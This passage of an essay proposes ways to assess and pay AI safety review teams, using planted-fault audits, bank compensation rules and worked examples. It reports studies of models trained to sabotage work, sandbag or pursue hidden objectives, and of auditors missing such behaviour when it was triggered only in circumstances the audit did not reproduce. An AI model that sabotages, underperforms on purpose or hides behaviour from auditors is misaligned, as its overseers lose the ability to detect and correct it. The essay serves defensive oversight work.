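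If the 40 faults came in ten groups of four, and a team always found all or none of a group, the test would be only as informative as one with ten independent faults. The gap between the teams would shrink from 2.3 standard deviations to 1.2. Organisers therefore need a variety of faults more than a large number. They should also report results by severity, since missing four dangerous faults is much worse than missing four trivial ones.

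### What auditors have found in practice

Researchers have run several exercises in which they train a flaw into an AI model and ask auditors to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes one from 2025 in which three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, came closest to testing a developer's own review. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and added two harmless ones. A researcher with a similar role in the company's real audits classified all five models correctly, given two hours and the output of an automated auditing tool. The tool's scores and summary exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged suspicious behaviour by the other two in individual transcripts, but those transcripts were lost among thousands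 of others. The test was fairly easy because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

Auditors do much worse when the people who plant the flaws try to fool them. In Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), an exercise led by the UK AI Security Institute, a team had to say which of five models were hiding their abilities. At first it classified only one correctly and wrongly flagged all three harmless models, which is a good reason to count false alarms. It classified two correctly after it was allowed to use more methods. Taylor and colleagues caution that one team and ten models are too few to estimate a detection rate.

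By April 2026 Anthropic had tested its own auditing methods in four such exercises. It says the first three audits succeeded, although in one the automated auditor working alone found only seven of ten planted quirks. The fourth audit missed a model that misbehaved only in circumstances the audit did not reproduce. The company's separate monitoring caught the behaviour, so a test of one safeguard can understate what a whole team would catch. The miss was also useful because it exposed a gap before anyone was harmed. If a company cut its auditors' pay after a result like this, the auditors would have a reason to ask for easier tests.

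These exercises show that a company can run planted-fault tests on AI models, but not that people who find planted faults are also better at finding natural ones. The two abilities may differ for several reasons.

The first is how people plant the faults. AuditBench consists of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, and an AI agent searched them using various tools. On average, the agent succeeded 51% of the time with models trained in one way and 22% with models trained in another. A team's score therefore means little on its own, and a company should compare teams only on the same faults. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools that did well when tested alone often failed to help the agent, so a company should test its team at work, not just the team's tools.

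Planted faults may also be too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Julian Minder and others showing that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, while a natural fault might be spread more widely. But the training can also damage the model in ways that hide the fault. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, describe models that could no longer explain their decisions after training, which gave auditors less evidence. When they retrained such models in a way that did less damage, one common method of reading a model's internal state tended to work better.

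A more basic difference is that people can only plant faults they have thought of. Organisers could reduce this problem by restoring natural faults that the company has already repaired in a closed test copy, then giving that copy to reviewers who have never seen those faults. This still wouldn't cover kinds of fault that nobody has encountered.

### Who should judge

Managers who benefit from a launch should not grade the team that can stop it. They can supply facts, such as how much time they allowed for a review. People outside the product side can grade the decision records, and a separate group can plant the faults. A board committee can receive the results and decide how to respond.

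The people who plant faults should earn a fixed salary. If they got a bonus for every fault the team missed, they would plant faults that were impossible to find. If they worked for the team's own manager, they might plant obvious ones. Taylor and colleagues used a referee to enforce limits on both sides, and a company could do the same.

Outside reviewers can also check the reasoning. In May 2026, METR published a review of a report in which Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, and it did not need to wait for a catastrophe to reach that conclusion. One such review isn't enough to judge a whole team, since good researchers sometimes write weak reports. But several would give a board information about the team that it couldn't get from counting incidents.

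Reviewers need access to more than the finished document. For a review in 2025, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report, written answers to questions, interviews with key employees and a draft critique by the company's own stress-testing team.

Independence is harder to arrange. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends independent third-party auditors, but notes that many experts on advanced AI hold shares in the companies that develop it. It adds that when clients pay their auditors directly, publishing the terms may improve the quality of the audit. It would also help if the board or a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to hire the reviewers, but only if it used that power. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the trust can now demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but had not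 asked for one.

### What banks did about pay

Banks also employ staff to restrain colleagues who earn money by taking risks. The *FSF Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009) set out how banks should pay these staff. The Financial Stability Forum, an international group of financial authorities, published the principles after the financial crisis that began in 2007, and its successor, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), still promotes them.

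Under the third principle, a bank must set the pay of its risk staff independently of the business they oversee, and managers in that business should have no influence over that pay. The Forum reasoned that risk staff lose their independence if short-term business results affect their pay. It also reasoned that if the pay is too low, the bank may not attract good enough people, and those it has may lack authority.

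An AI developer could follow this by paying reviewers a mostly fixed salary, similar to that of the researchers whose models they review. Giving reviewers shares is more of a problem than it is at a bank. A risk officer who owns shares in a large bank can still be fairly independent of one trading desk, but when a company earns most of its money from a few models, its share price depends heavily on the launches that reviewers may have to delay.

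The evidence that governments adopted the principles is much clearer than the evidence that the principles worked. The FSB reported in 2019 that all its member jurisdictions had implemented them for the banks they considered significant, but that doesn't show that banks took fewer bad risks as a result. Governments also made banks hold more capital after the crisis, so even if bank failures clearly fell, we couldn't tell how much of the fall was due to the changes in pay. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervision, acknowledged in its guide to checking compliance that some details of good practice remained uncertain.

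The Forum also warned that firms that paid little attention to the issue might adopt policies that looked compliant but had no substance. An AI developer could do the same by giving its safety team a separate pay committee and then letting product managers advise the committee on every raise.

### Deferred pay

Another of the Forum's principles is that a bank should hold back bonuses until it is clear how the risks behind them turned out. Deferring pay could discourage people on a safety team from hiding bad news. Suppose a reviewer hides a worrying test result, and each year there is a 20% chance that the company finds out. The company has deferred $50,000 of the reviewer's pay and will cancel it if it discovers the concealment before paying it.

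| Length of deferral | Chance of discovery in time | Expected loss for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20% | $10,000 |
| 3 years | 49% | $24,400 |
| 5 years | 67% | $33,600 |

If concealing the result earned the reviewer a $30,000 launch bonus, only the five-year deferral would make concealment unprofitable. Removing the launch bonus would be simpler and work immediately.

If the company cancels deferred pay whenever an incident occurs, it punishes people for bad luck several years later. It should cancel the pay only for something the person did, such as hiding evidence or knowingly skipping a required test. Deferred pay can also discourage people from raising concerns, as unvested shares can, so people who leave or lose their jobs should keep the money unless an independent panel finds misconduct.

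### Two invented teams

Team A has had a clean year and Team B has had a serious incident. Both reviewed similar models.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | 0 | 1 |
| Decision records with an adequate grade for evidence | 3 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Average Brier score on the same 50 forecasts (lower is better) | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Planted faults found | 28 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| False alarms on 20 clean items | 1 | 2 |
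| Serious known faults repaired on time | 4 of 10 | 27 of 30 |
| Outside reviewers' view | Evidence does not support the conclusions | Evidence supports the conclusions, with one gap |

A board that looked only at incidents would reward Team A. It might even penalize Team B for its 30 known faults, although Team B may have searched harder.

The planted-fault test changes the assessment of each team much more than its incident record does. This example assumes that a sound team has a 2% yearly risk of an incident and finds 90% of planted faults, while an unsound team has a 6% risk and finds 70%. Each team starts with a 50% probability of being sound. Using the earlier likelihood ratios, Team B's incident lowers that probability to 25%, but its score of 36 then raises it to 97%. Team A's clean year raises its probability to 51%, but its score of 28 then lowers it to 0.2%.

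Those figures imply too much certainty, because the faults are unlikely to be fully independent. If the faults came in ten groups of four, Team B would end at 52% and Team A at 18%. The test would then only just offset Team B's incident, and the board would have to rely more on the other components, though it would still have no reason to prefer Team A.

The board should investigate Team B's incident before it decides anything. It can compare the decision record with the test logs and ask reviewers who don't know the outcome what they would have done. If these checks support the team's decision, nobody on the team should lose pay or a promotion over the incident. The company should still repair the fault and raise its estimate of the risk for similar models.

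The most urgent step is to have someone else check the models Team A has already approved, since they may contain faults the team missed. The board should also find out why the records are poor. If product managers allowed too little time for reviews, the board should hold them responsible. If the team had enough time, it needs training and a new test with different faults. Dismissal makes sense only if the work stays poor, or if someone knowingly hid or invented evidence. Team A shouldn't get a bonus for its clean year.

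### Objections

The assessment would take time from people who could be making models safer. Taylor and colleagues gave their auditors 240 person-hours for five models, or 48 hours per model. At that rate, 40 models would take 1,920 hours, about a year's work for one person. The same 40 models would take 16 hours at the pace of the two-hour audit by Treutlein and colleagues, but that audit was also easier. Neither figure includes the time needed to make the flawed models.

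A company can reduce the workload by planting many of the faults in test code and reports, which take less time to prepare, and by spreading 40 faults over a year. It could also use AI agents as auditors. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* recommends them because human auditors can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer, vary in skill, and include few experts. But an agent's score is evidence only about the agent, so if people make the final decision on real models, the company has to test those people too.

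Developers may also object that outsiders would learn their secrets. Reviewers can sign confidentiality agreements and publish their conclusions without the sensitive details, but readers then need to know whether the missing parts matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered work with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies had not redacted anything important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Every outside review could easily include a similar sentence.

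Judges who share the team's assumptions are a harder problem, because they would plant the wrong faults as well as approve the wrong records. Exchanges between companies can help. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, and Anthropic explained that developers often publish their safety research late or not at all, which can create blind spots. But researchers at rival companies may have similar training, so a company should also let some people from other fields design faults, and treat any fault that everyone missed as a reason to doubt its assumptions.

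The last objection is that a successful safety team may not always be good for the world. Some people who worry about catastrophic AI risk argue that visible failures are what persuade companies and governments to act. A team that prevents small incidents may remove warning signs without removing the danger, and so weaken pressure for stronger measures such as strict laws or a treaty. The company might also have done the same work anyway after an embarrassing incident.

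The argument can make sense. If a small incident does 100 units of harm and raises the chance of better laws by 2 percentage points, those laws would have to prevent more than 5,000 units for allowing the incident to reduce harm on average. Someone who expects a catastrophe without new laws could easily believe they would prevent that much.

But a company can publish a warning without letting the harm happen. If publishing a near miss raises the chance of better laws by 1 percentage point, and letting the incident happen adds only 1 more, the laws would have to prevent more than 10,000 units of harm to justify the incident. The calculation assumes that the incident stays small and that governments respond well, and a safety team can't be sure of either. The people harmed also would not have consented to being used as a warning.

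The objection is a reason not to reward a team for making problems invisible. Team B should get credit for publishing as much as it can, without helping attackers, about its near misses and the planted faults it failed to find, even when the results embarrass the company. These results may alarm people less than a real attack would, so they replace only part of the pressure an incident creates.
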